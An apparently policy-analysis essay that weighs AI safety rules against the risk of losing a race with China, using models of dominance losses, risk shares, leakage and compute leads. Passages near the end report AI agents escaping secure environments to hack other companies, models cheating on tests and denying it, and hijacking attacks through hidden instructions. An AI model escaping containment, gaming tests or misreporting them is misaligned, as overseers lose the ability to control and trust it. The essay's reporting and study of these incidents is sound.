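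Whether a lead lasts depends largely on whether the threatened country adapts as fast as the leader advances, and it may not. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which America began building in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If progress sped up tenfold, those eleven years would contain more than a century of progress at today's rate. But Pimpale's version would give years of warning, because nobody can hide thousands of satellites and interceptors. Winter-Levy worries more about a sudden improvement in how a state analyses the intelligence it already collects, since its rivals might not notice. He and Lalwani treat a very fast takeoff as the main exception to their optimism.

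Most of this debate is about whether the United States could disarm China or Russia. An American government calculating L needs to know whether China could disarm the United States, which looks harder. American submarines sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific, while Soviet ones had to pass through narrow gaps where the US Navy could listen for them. But the United States has no mobile missile launchers on land, so it relies heavily on those submarines. A home state with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf has no nuclear deterrent for the rival to overcome.

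A rival could gain a great deal without defeating nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which overturns the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves it intact but lets a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries. Nuclear weapons protect a country's territory and government better than they protect its allies, trade or influence. In the formula for L, losing these is part of the harm from merely being behind, which may be far from zero.

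### Whether the leader would use its advantage

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to ethical and political limits on the use of force. Its technological superiority also failed to give it control of Vietnam or Afghanistan. Neither case is very reassuring, because American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence about a different government with a different technology, and the guerrillas in Vietnam and Afghanistan outlasted soldiers who eventually went home. A state that leads in AI may not even have to attack, since, as Pimpale notes, a credible threat to win any war would give it enormous leverage. And if its advantage lasts, every future leader of that state would have to show restraint.

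### The probability that belongs in L

The chance of dominance, p, is the product of the chances of the separate steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. This assumption makes a big difference because an intelligence explosion would make several of the other steps more likely. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | With an intelligence explosion | With gradual progress |
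|---|---|---|
| AI progress takes this form | 40% | 60% |
| The lead survives copying, theft and sabotage | 70% | 20% |
| It becomes much greater military power | 80% | 50% |
| Nuclear weapons no longer deter | 50% | 10% |
| The leader chooses to dominate | 60% | 60% |
| All of these happen | 6.7% | 0.4% |

Adding the two columns gives a p of about 7%, nearly all of it from the explosion. Ignoring the connection would mean averaging each of the four later steps across the two columns, weighted 40 to 60, and multiplying the averages, which gives only 3.9%. Sceptics who list many doubtful premises and multiply their probabilities can easily make this mistake.

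A smaller correction goes in the other direction. L applies only when no catastrophe follows the rival's win, and explosions are more likely to end in catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is 30% with an explosion and 5% without one, explosions make up 33% of the cases without a catastrophe, not 40%, and p falls to about 6%.

Suppose that living under a dominant rival is as bad as dying, and that being behind does no harm otherwise. Then L/D equals p. The safety measure in the earlier worked example was worthwhile as long as L/D stayed below about 0.43, so it is clearly worthwhile if p is 6% or 7%. For p to reach 0.43, each of the five steps would have to be about 85% likely. A reader whom Aschenbrenner has fully convinced might well put each at 90%, which makes p 59%, and should then reject the measure. If dominance is only half as bad as death, p would have to exceed 87% for the measure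 not to be worthwhile.

Even these figures are too high for most safety measures, because they describe an average rival lead. A measure that delays the home state by three months changes the winner only in races that the home state would otherwise have won by less than three months. In those races, a rival that keeps to its own schedule also wins by less than three months. A government estimating the loss from a delay should therefore use the value of L for a short lead, which would become dominance only in an extremely fast explosion.

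## What citizens would lose under a rival's dominance

Even if a rival's lead were certain to end in dominance, the loss to home citizens could be modest or nearly as bad as death, depending on how the rival used its power. The harm has three parts. Some citizens die in a war or under coercion, the survivors are poorer, and they lose self-government and civil liberties. Let m be the share of citizens killed, and let y and g be the shares of the value of their remaining lives that survivors lose through lower income and lost liberty. Then

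loss under dominance ÷ D = m + (1 − m) × (y + g)

A permanent dictatorship belongs in L as long as human rulers control the AI, even though it might look like an AI catastrophe because it would disempower most people. A government that also listed it among the catastrophes would count the same harm twice.

### Deaths and lost income

Deaths are the easiest part to value. A war that killed 1% of Americans, 3.4 million people, would add only 0.01 to the ratio. But Germany's occupation of Poland in the Second World War killed roughly one in six of the country's prewar citizens, a loss of about 0.17 before counting any harm to survivors. Germany's occupation of France killed a much smaller share, so past occupations give a very wide range for m.

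Lost income matters less than one might expect. On Jones's figures, an American consumes about $56,000 a year and has perhaps forty years left. Losing 20% of that consumption would cost $448,000, or 4.5% of the value of a life valued at $10 million. Losing half of it would take away 11%. Large cuts hurt somewhat more than this suggests, because people give up the least important things first. A study showing that democracies are richer than autocracies would help to estimate y, but it would not measure how much people value freedom for its own sake.

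Citizens would also benefit somewhat from the rival's AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assigns a payoff of A to the country that develops AGI first. It assigns a smaller but still positive payoff of B to the other country, because that country can adopt the technology later. The economic loss from coming second is therefore A − B, not A.

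L compares a rival's lead with a safe home lead, so citizens can lose even if they are no poorer than they are today. If a home lead would double consumption and a rival's lead would leave it unchanged, each American would lose $2.2 million under the rival's lead. D would also rise, to $12.2 million, because a catastrophe would destroy the gain from a home lead as well, and the ratio of L to D would be 0.18. If enough of the rival's AI spread to raise American consumption by half, the ratio would fall to 0.09.

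Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive without estimating it. They allow that the second country might do better than the first, which would make the economic part of L negative. But B also depends on whether the leader lets others use its technology. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. If China led, it could likewise deny chips to the United States.

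### Self-government and civil liberties

If the rival kills few people, a ratio well above 0.2 has to come mostly from g. US agencies have a standard price for a death but none for self-government, so it may help to think of g in years of life. Someone with forty years left and a g of 0.2 would give up eight of those years to spend the rest free. A g of 1 means that no year under the rival would be worth living.

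Amodei argues for a very high g in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. Today's autocrats are limited by what people are willing to do for them, and AI could remove that limit. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Personalised AI agents could get to know someone over years and talk them into loyalty. Amodei's worst case is a global totalitarian dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

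Amodei also writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's AI-enabled repression. A national calculation in Washington doesn't count that suffering. For g to be high, the rival has to govern Americans, directly or through a government that takes its orders. Other harms can reach them without this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own, the Chinese government could have used it to penetrate critical American infrastructure. That would be serious, but most people's lives would go on. (Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supplies the US defence and intelligence agencies, so it has a commercial interest in this argument too.)

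China's 1.4 billion people already live under the Chinese government, and few would say their lives are worth nothing. This is good evidence against a g of 1 for dominance by today's China. It is weaker evidence about a China with the tools Amodei describes, or about how Beijing would treat foreigners who resisted it. Beijing has used AI surveillance to repress the Uyghurs, so some groups might lose much more than the average.

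A dominated country, unlike a dead population, might recover its freedom. The philosopher Hook (1962) doubted that a country under Soviet rule could do so. He argued that a Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered a resistance movement, and that the community would hand the resisters over. Eastern Europe did eventually escape, but the Soviet Union never had that monopoly, so Hook's argument was never tested. A state with a monopoly on advanced AI could make the same threat.

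Recovery also has to come fairly soon to help people who are alive now. Soviet control of Eastern Europe lasted about 45 years, longer than the average American has left to live. If dominance lasted twenty years, g would fall by about half. The possibility of recovery matters much more to someone who counts future generations, since they might regain their freedom, whereas extinction is permanent.

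A dominant rival may not want to govern Americans. Mateusz, in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that China's wish to lead in AI and expand its power is not the same as a wish for world domination. China and the United States also share some interests. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but thinks even dictatorships want to prevent large bioterrorist attacks. China would also have reason to keep a rich trading partner prosperous, though less if AI did most of the work it now pays foreigners to do.

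A home lead would not guarantee liberty either. Amodei warns that democratic governments could turn the same tools on their own people, because AI takes so few people to operate. If a home lead had a 10% chance of ending in an equally bad domestic tyranny, g would fall by a tenth.

### What countries pay for defence

Defence budgets give a rough idea of what citizens will pay to stay independent. The United States spends about 3% of GDP on defence, or $2,550 per person a year, which comes to roughly $100,000 over forty years. If this spending lowers the chance of foreign domination over that period by ten percentage points, each American is paying about $1 million per domination avoided, and the ratio is 0.1. If it lowers the chance by fifty points, the ratio is 0.02.

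Nobody knows how much military spending reduces the risk of a rival's dominance. The military budget also pays for alliances and distant wars, and people might be willing to pay far more than they currently have to. In the early 1960s, the United States spent about 9% of GDP on its military.

Another problem with the comparison is that the $1 million is based on what a government actually spends, while the $10 million is not. Measured against Chevalier's $0.75 million a life, which comes from spending on asteroid defence, the same $1 million gives a ratio of about 1.4. Defence spending can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on how the government values a life.

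Willingness to fight is another possible measure of how much people value independence. In a YouGov survey, 16% of Americans said they would volunteer for military service if the country were under imminent threat of invasion. But one soldier hardly changes the result of a war, so even people who value independence very highly may prefer to let others fight.

### Better dead than red

The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies that the ratio is at least 1. Eleanor Roosevelt seems to have believed it. In a passage from his autobiography reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell recalled his horror when she said in a BBC discussion that she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to Communism.

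Russell wrote in 1958 that if the only alternatives were Communist domination and human extinction, Communist domination would be the lesser evil. He did not expect it to be mild. Hayhurst recounts that ten years earlier Russell had feared a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would send almost everyone with an education to labour camps in Siberia, and had argued that Communism must be wiped out. By his own account, quoted in The Harvard Crimson, his aim throughout was to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster. By 1958 the Soviet Union had its own nuclear weapons, so resisting it had become more dangerous, even if he thought no better of Soviet rule.

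Cold War polls seem to show that Americans were much more willing than Britons to choose nuclear war over Communism. According to *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibition on civil defence, 82% of Americans preferred nuclear war to Communism during the Berlin crisis of 1961. The exhibition gives neither the pollster nor the wording of the question. *Time* reported that when Gallup asked Britons during a Berlin crisis whether they would rather be Red than dead, 31% chose Red, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer.

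Britons and Americans may have had different odds of survival in mind when they answered. Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war, while *The Shadow Of Death* describes many Americans as not yet having accepted how vulnerable they were. Someone who expects a 50% chance of dying in a war, and still prefers it to Communist rule, shows only that they consider Communist rule more than roughly half as bad as dying. *Public mood*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that by 1984 Americans thought they could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. Most still opposed Communism, but they no longer wanted to confront the Soviet Union.

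Americans were also more cautious about actual policies than about slogans. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports that just after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, only 24% wanted US forces to overthrow Fidel Castro. Support was 19% among those who thought this would probably start an all-out war with Russia and 36% among those who did not. But a Communist Cuba was a much smaller loss than a Communist United States, so this is weak evidence about the ratio for dominance.

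During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy privately put the odds of war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war would have killed a third of Americans, the lower figure means each of them had an 11% chance of dying, in a dispute over something much less serious than Soviet rule. Kennedy may have thought that leaving the missiles in Cuba was dangerous too, in which case 11% overstates the added risk he chose to take.

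Hook called the choice between nuclear war and surrender absurd, because the balance of terror was already preventing both. *Civil Defense* made the same reply to the diplomat George Kennan, who had said it was better to be Red than dead. They were right about policy, and governments deciding on AI safety also choose between probabilities of two bad outcomes. If most people would rather be Red than dead, their L/D is below 1. But the case for the example safety measure depends on whether L/D is above or below about 0.43.

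### From the loss under dominance to a verdict

Suppose that being behind a rival that doesn't dominate is a loss of 0.05 of D, about as bad as losing a fifth of one's consumption. The table combines this with three values for the loss under dominance and three for p, the chance that a rival's lead becomes dominance. The values of 7% and 59% are the sceptical and convinced estimates from earlier. Each cell gives L/D and then the largest loss of speed at which the example measure is still worthwhile.

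| Loss under dominance ÷ D | p = 7% | p = 59% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 (13.8 points) | 0.08 (9.8 points) | 0.10 (8.0 points) |
| 0.3 | 0.07 (11.3 points) | 0.20 (4.3 points) | 0.30 (2.9 points) |
| 1 | 0.12 (7.0 points) | 0.61 (1.4 points) | 1.00 (0.9 points) |

The measure has a two-point speed penalty, so in the table it fails only when the rival's dominance is both as bad as death and more likely than not.

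With p at 59%, the verdict changes once the loss under dominance passes about 0.7. A loss that large means that a person with forty years left would rather have twelve free years than all forty under the rival. Even if dominance were certain, the verdict would change only if they preferred 23 free years to the full forty. Some people would, and more might if the rival's rule were as bad as Amodei fears. But a government that rejects the measure should be prepared to say that its average citizen would choose the fewer free years.

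### The same loss seen from Beijing

A Chinese official could use the same formula with the United States as the rival, and would find plenty of support for a high L in American writing. Amodei wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily, contain them, and use intelligence services to weaken them from within. He also suggests that autocracy may no longer be acceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists. Anthropic wants to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the arrival of Mythos Preview to facing a Gatling gun while still sharpening swords.

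American dominance could end the rule of China's leaders. Ordinary Chinese citizens might lose much less, and if they gained civil liberties without a war, some would be better off. A national calculation should count the citizens' loss, but the leaders make the calculation and are biased toward counting their own. American officials have a similar bias, since under Chinese dominance they would lose power and status that most Americans never had.

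Mateusz observes that people who want the United States to race tend to assume that its dominance would be good, or to ignore whether it would be good for other countries. A purely national calculation may leave out Chinese losses, but it still has to account for what China does to avoid them. Suppose fear of American dominance led China to cut back on safety, raising the risk of catastrophe if China wins from 10% to 20%. With L/D at 0.3 and an 80% chance that the United States is first, the expected loss to Americans would rise by about $48 trillion, nearly six times what the example safety measure is worth.

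## How much of the catastrophe risk comes from a country's own developers

American safety rules would do little about that extra danger, because it would arise in Chinese laboratories. What a government can achieve by regulating its own developers, or by paying for their safety work, depends on how much of the total risk they cause. The total chance of a catastrophe is q·a + (1 − q)·b, and q·a is the part that begins at home, so

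home share = q·a / [q·a + (1 − q)·b]

Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of being first. American developers then account for 80% of the catastrophe risk if Chinese developers are as risky as they are, and about 67% if Chinese developers are twice as risky.

| Home state's chance of being first | Rival half as risky | Equally risky | Rival twice as risky | Rival four times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
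| 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |

The bottom row roughly describes China's position. If both countries' developers are equally risky, four fifths of the danger to Chinese citizens comes from American laboratories, which the Chinese government cannot regulate. A country with no frontier developers has a home share of zero.

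The home share limits how much of the risk money can remove. Jones's baseline assumes that unlimited spending could eliminate half of it. If a government can reach only its own developers, and can eliminate half of the risk they cause, a home share of 80% brings the removable part down to 40% of the total, and a share of 67% brings it down to 33%. With all ten years of costs counted, spending in Jones's model became worthwhile once the total risk passed about 2.4%. That threshold rises to 3% with a home share of 80%, to 3.6% with 67%, and to 12% with 20%. (The thresholds are lower for spending that also makes foreign systems safer, such as published research.)

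The home share is smaller if *a* includes catastrophes that a defeated rival causes. If two of the ten percentage points in *a* come from the rival's weaker systems, American developers cause 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 of the 10 points, and their share is 64% instead of 80%. This correction applies mainly to misuse, because a terrorist group can use a weaker model if it is capable enough and doesn't refuse.

### Who is likely to be first

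The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has found the best Chinese models to be months behind the best US ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, and found it eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In June the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI found about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

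Some rankings make the race look closer. On Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). With that gap, people would prefer the American model's answer only about 56% of the time. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

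Harder tests show a wider gap. A week after K3 came out, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The strongest American models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. These tests cover only hacking, though, and K3 did finish the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

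Programming tests show a similar pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and three American models at 81–90%. On a private test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and the same three models scored 61–80%. The private test is probably the better guide, because public problems can end up in a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between two recent Anthropic models on coding, while CAISI found it well below an older Anthropic model. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but the British institute took part in the K3 tests and reached the same conclusion.

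All this is indirect evidence about q, because q concerns a future system. A lead of several months today could disappear before anyone builds AGI. The American advantage in compute should last longer, but it depends on policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government allowed the sale of advanced chips to China, the United States would add only about twice as much. So 80% is a reasonable guess for q while export controls hold, but it is too high if the government abandons them.

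### Whether Chinese developers are more dangerous

Seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The five American companies average 1.8 and the three Chinese companies average 0.7, on a scale where an A is worth four points and a D is worth one. But the American scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, which scored lower than two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

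The grades for "existential safety" are the most relevant to a and b, because they cover companies' strategies and research for keeping very capable AI under control. The countries differ less on these grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+ and Google DeepMind got a D. Every other company failed, including Meta, xAI and all three Chinese companies.

These scores are not probabilities, so half the points does not mean twice the chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts relied mostly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute admits that this makes poor transparency hard to tell apart from poor practice. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI did not answer its survey. Chinese companies also work under different regulations, which put less emphasis on companies publishing their own safety policies. The Institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese rules to reduce this bias, but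 some may remain.

American practices are also changing. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, complains on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies plan to release systems even if they are demonstrably unsafe. An estimate of *a* that relies on older promises is therefore too low.

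Direct tests of the models give clearer evidence about misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models it tested. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting similar work.

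Both GLM-5.2 and K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. A user with some skill can remove a downloaded model's tendency to refuse, so even excellent safeguards would not last long. American companies keep their most capable models on their own servers and run them with filters. When CAISI tested safeguards, it left the American filters on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines from the downloaded weights. This is the right comparison for a government worried about terrorists, because terrorists could download GLM-5.2 too. It is a less fair comparison of how carefully the companies train their models.

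An opinion article in Just Security argues that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a proper American standard for trustworthy AI. That standard combines several problems. One, ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, has little to do with catastrophe. Another is hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded, although American models resisted longer when CAISI tailored attacks to each model.

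The gap in safeguards becomes more dangerous as Chinese models get better. Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and concluded that it had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Anthropic's own Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this conclusion needs independent confirmation. The security company Irregular provided some a month later, when it found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, and also that it broke instructions and cheated on tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

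Cheating is a mild form of the behaviour that makes loss of control possible, since a model that cheats is pursuing a high score instead of what its developers wanted. It is common outside China too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

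The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker runs AI agents through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and counts how often they cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models tested, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) lists open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers, along with one from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

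The Chinese models did much worse than the best American ones and better than the worst. The rates are uncertain because there were only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

### What the 2026 incidents add

The best-known failures of control so far happened at American companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. Parrack writes that OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*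 that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

These events are a good reason to raise one's estimate of *a*, though none of them was close to a catastrophe. The developers with the highest safety grades could not keep their own agents inside a test environment. The *AI Safety Index* used evidence only up to 3 June, so its grades do not reflect the summer's events.

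The incidents are much weaker evidence on whether American developers are riskier than Chinese ones. American companies have the most capable agents, and a weaker agent may fail to escape. Once Chinese developers have equally capable agents, they could face the same problems, perhaps with less preparation. The incidents may therefore be a reason to raise b as well.

On this evidence, it seems reasonable to put b between a and twice a. Chinese developers publish less about safety, and their practice of releasing weights makes misuse easier. The evidence that the two countries differ on loss of control is weak, and American companies differ from one another at least as much. If q is 80%, the home share is between 67% and 80%. These tests don't provide the kind of evidence a government would need to support the view that China is four times as risky.

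Another difficulty with b is that it describes a world in which China has won, which might happen in several ways. China might steal an American system, make a sudden discovery, or build steadily while the United States held back. Its developers would have very different amounts of time for safety work in each case, and today's safety grades are a poor guide to any of them.

Because American companies vary so widely in how careful they are, the government might lower *a* considerably without China's cooperation if it could bring the most careless developers up to the standard of the most careful.

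### When home developers stop, risk moves abroad

With a home share of 80%, shutting down American AI development would probably remove much less than 80% of the risk, because some of the risk would move abroad. Something similar happens when one country taxes carbon. Some factories move to countries without a tax, and some of the emissions cut at home reappear there. Economists call this leakage and measure it as the increase in emissions abroad divided by the decrease at home.

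In the earlier example, q is 80% and a and b are both 10%. The total risk is 10%, of which 8 percentage points come from American developers and 2 from Chinese ones. If American developers stop and China carries on as before, China is certain to be first. The American part falls from 8 points to zero and the Chinese part rises from 2 points to 10, so the total is still 10% and leakage is 100%.

In the formula, the leakage rate always equals b/a, because lowering q by one percentage point removes 0.01a of risk from home developers and adds 0.01b from Chinese ones. If Chinese developers are twice as risky, leakage is 200%, and a shutdown raises the total risk from 12% to 20%. Home developers accounted for 67% of the risk before the shutdown, so a government that used their share to predict the effect of stopping could be badly wrong.

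The formula probably overstates leakage, because it assumes that China's developers would behave the same way without American competition. They might spend more time on safety once nobody was ahead of them. They would also advance more slowly, with no new American models to copy. If these changes lowered b from 10% to 6%, the Chinese part would rise from 2 points to 6, leakage would be 50%, and the total risk would fall from 10% to 6%.

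Halving the risk from American systems without slowing their development would also bring the total to 6%, with 4 points from the United States and 2 from China. A government that counts only its own citizens would find the shutdown much worse, because China would then be certain to lead. With L/D at 0.3, Americans' expected loss would be about 34% of D after the shutdown, compared with about 11% if American developers became safer without slowing down.

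### Home progress also feeds the rival's risk

Leakage means that developers in one country do more when those in the other do less. But they also learn from each other. Astral Codex Ten argues that most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it. If so, a more powerful American model can lead to Chinese developers having one sooner, with less time to make it safe.

Developers pass on some methods by publishing them, and others unintentionally through distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did well in general rankings but badly at writing attacks. Distillation can copy a model's abilities, but not the filters and monitoring that a company runs as separate systems around the model.

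Theft could be worse, because the thief gets the whole model at once. Others besides China could steal a model. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy among its staff, a Saudi national whom the FBI arrested.

In the earlier example with a total risk of 10%, the United States wins safely in 72% of cases. If another state steals the winning model in a fifth of these cases and runs it with little monitoring, and each stolen copy has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, theft raises the total risk by 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 1.4 percentage points, to 11.4%.

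Whether those 1.4 points belong in the home share depends on what the share is for. If the United States counts the disaster as foreign because it would begin in a foreign data centre, its home share is 70%. But the model would be American, and better security at an American company could have prevented the theft. If the disaster is counted as domestic for those reasons, the home share is 83%. The 83% figure is the useful one for deciding how much to spend, because it includes everything that action at home could prevent. A government that used the 70% figure would leave out risk that its own security rules could address, amounting to about an eighth of the total.

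## How far safety measures would slow the leading country

Good security protects a lead but, like most other safety measures, takes time to put in place. The worked example assumed that its measure lowered the home state's chance of being first by two percentage points (ε). Whether real measures would lower it that much depends on how long they delay the home state's developers and how close the rival is. Published estimates of the delay range from a few days for testing and reporting rules to about a year for a tight cap on research compute.

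### Testing and reporting rules

In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated what American safety bills would cost developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ask the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and Alexander guesses their budgets are $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company to do the work itself, which is at most 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%.

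Alexander starts from an American compute lead of about ten to one. If training costs rise by 2%, American developers can train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times. Alexander reckons that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years. If every doubling of compute buys the same amount of time, the loss is

log(10 / 9.8) ÷ log(10) × (1 to 2 years) = 3 to 6 days

Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, matter far more. If dropping them cut the compute lead to a two-to-one ratio, the same conversion would give a loss of 8 to 17 months, about eighty times as much.

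Rohit Krishnan replies in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the direct cost of safety rules is a poor measure of how much they would slow a company. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, yet Krishnan thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. Safety rules could slow an AI company in a similar way if researchers have to wait for approval between experiments. Krishnan also expects the rules to grow once they exist, as financial regulation did after 2008.

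Krishnan doesn't estimate how much Facebook's lawyers slow it down, so the size of this effect is a guess. If friction made safety rules ten times as costly as Alexander thinks, their cost would rise from 2% to 20%, and they would slow the leading country by one to two months. That delay could decide a close race, but it is still much smaller than the loss from selling China the chips.

Krishnan concludes that the answer depends on the kind of race. If AI improves gradually and the United States keeps a tenfold compute lead, rules for model developers would barely slow the country down. If AI starts improving itself and China is close behind, even a month's delay matters. Alexander also assumes that China cares more about applications than about superintelligence, but Krishnan doubts that this will last. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, says he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese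 government has often moved money quickly into industries it considers strategic.

### Security requirements

Alexander thinks some safety rules could lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and defences that stop an AI from hacking its way out also block hacking by Chinese spies. Parrack adds that slower development would give the leading labs time to fix weaknesses that hostile states could exploit.

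Strict security also slows researchers down by making models and code harder to access. Suppose it delays them by a month but prevents a theft that would otherwise have a one-in-five chance of wiping out a 7.5-month lead. The theft would have shortened the lead by 1.5 months on average, so security lengthens the expected lead by about two weeks. Krishnan is more sceptical. The companies already spend a lot on protecting weights worth billions of dollars, and Krishnan sees little sign that theft is currently driving Chinese progress. If the chance of such a theft is only one in ten, the same security shortens the expected lead by about a week.

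### How much room the compute lead gives

Alexander estimates the American lead in compute at ten to one, Parrack at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at roughly seven to one. Wang also puts American models six to nine months ahead. Spending plans suggest that the compute lead will last if chip exports stay controlled. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

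Parrack argues that the American advantage in compute matters more than a few months' lead in models, because AI now does much of the research and compute determines how much AI a lab can run. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Research speeds up by less than that because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack roughly estimates that the American lab would do research 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable AI.

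That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed follows the square root of compute, an American lab could match its rival's pace with 29% of its own compute. With 57%, it would have twice the rival's research compute and do research about 1.4 times as fast as the rival, so its lead would still grow while the other 43% went to safety, security and customers.

But if American labs already do research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should be growing by most of a month every month. Estimates made during 2026 mostly put the lead at six to nine months, with no clear trend. The speed advantage Parrack describes may only be starting to appear, as AI takes over more of the research. Chinese developers may also be making up the difference by copying. In that case an American slowdown would shrink the lead by less than it seems, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to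 distil and worse algorithms to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*.

The case for slowing down is weakest if Chinese researchers are better at getting results from limited compute, because they would then keep their pace when the Americans slowed. Alexander finds no strong evidence that they have this advantage, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Chinese developers therefore seem to depend quite heavily on American chips and models.

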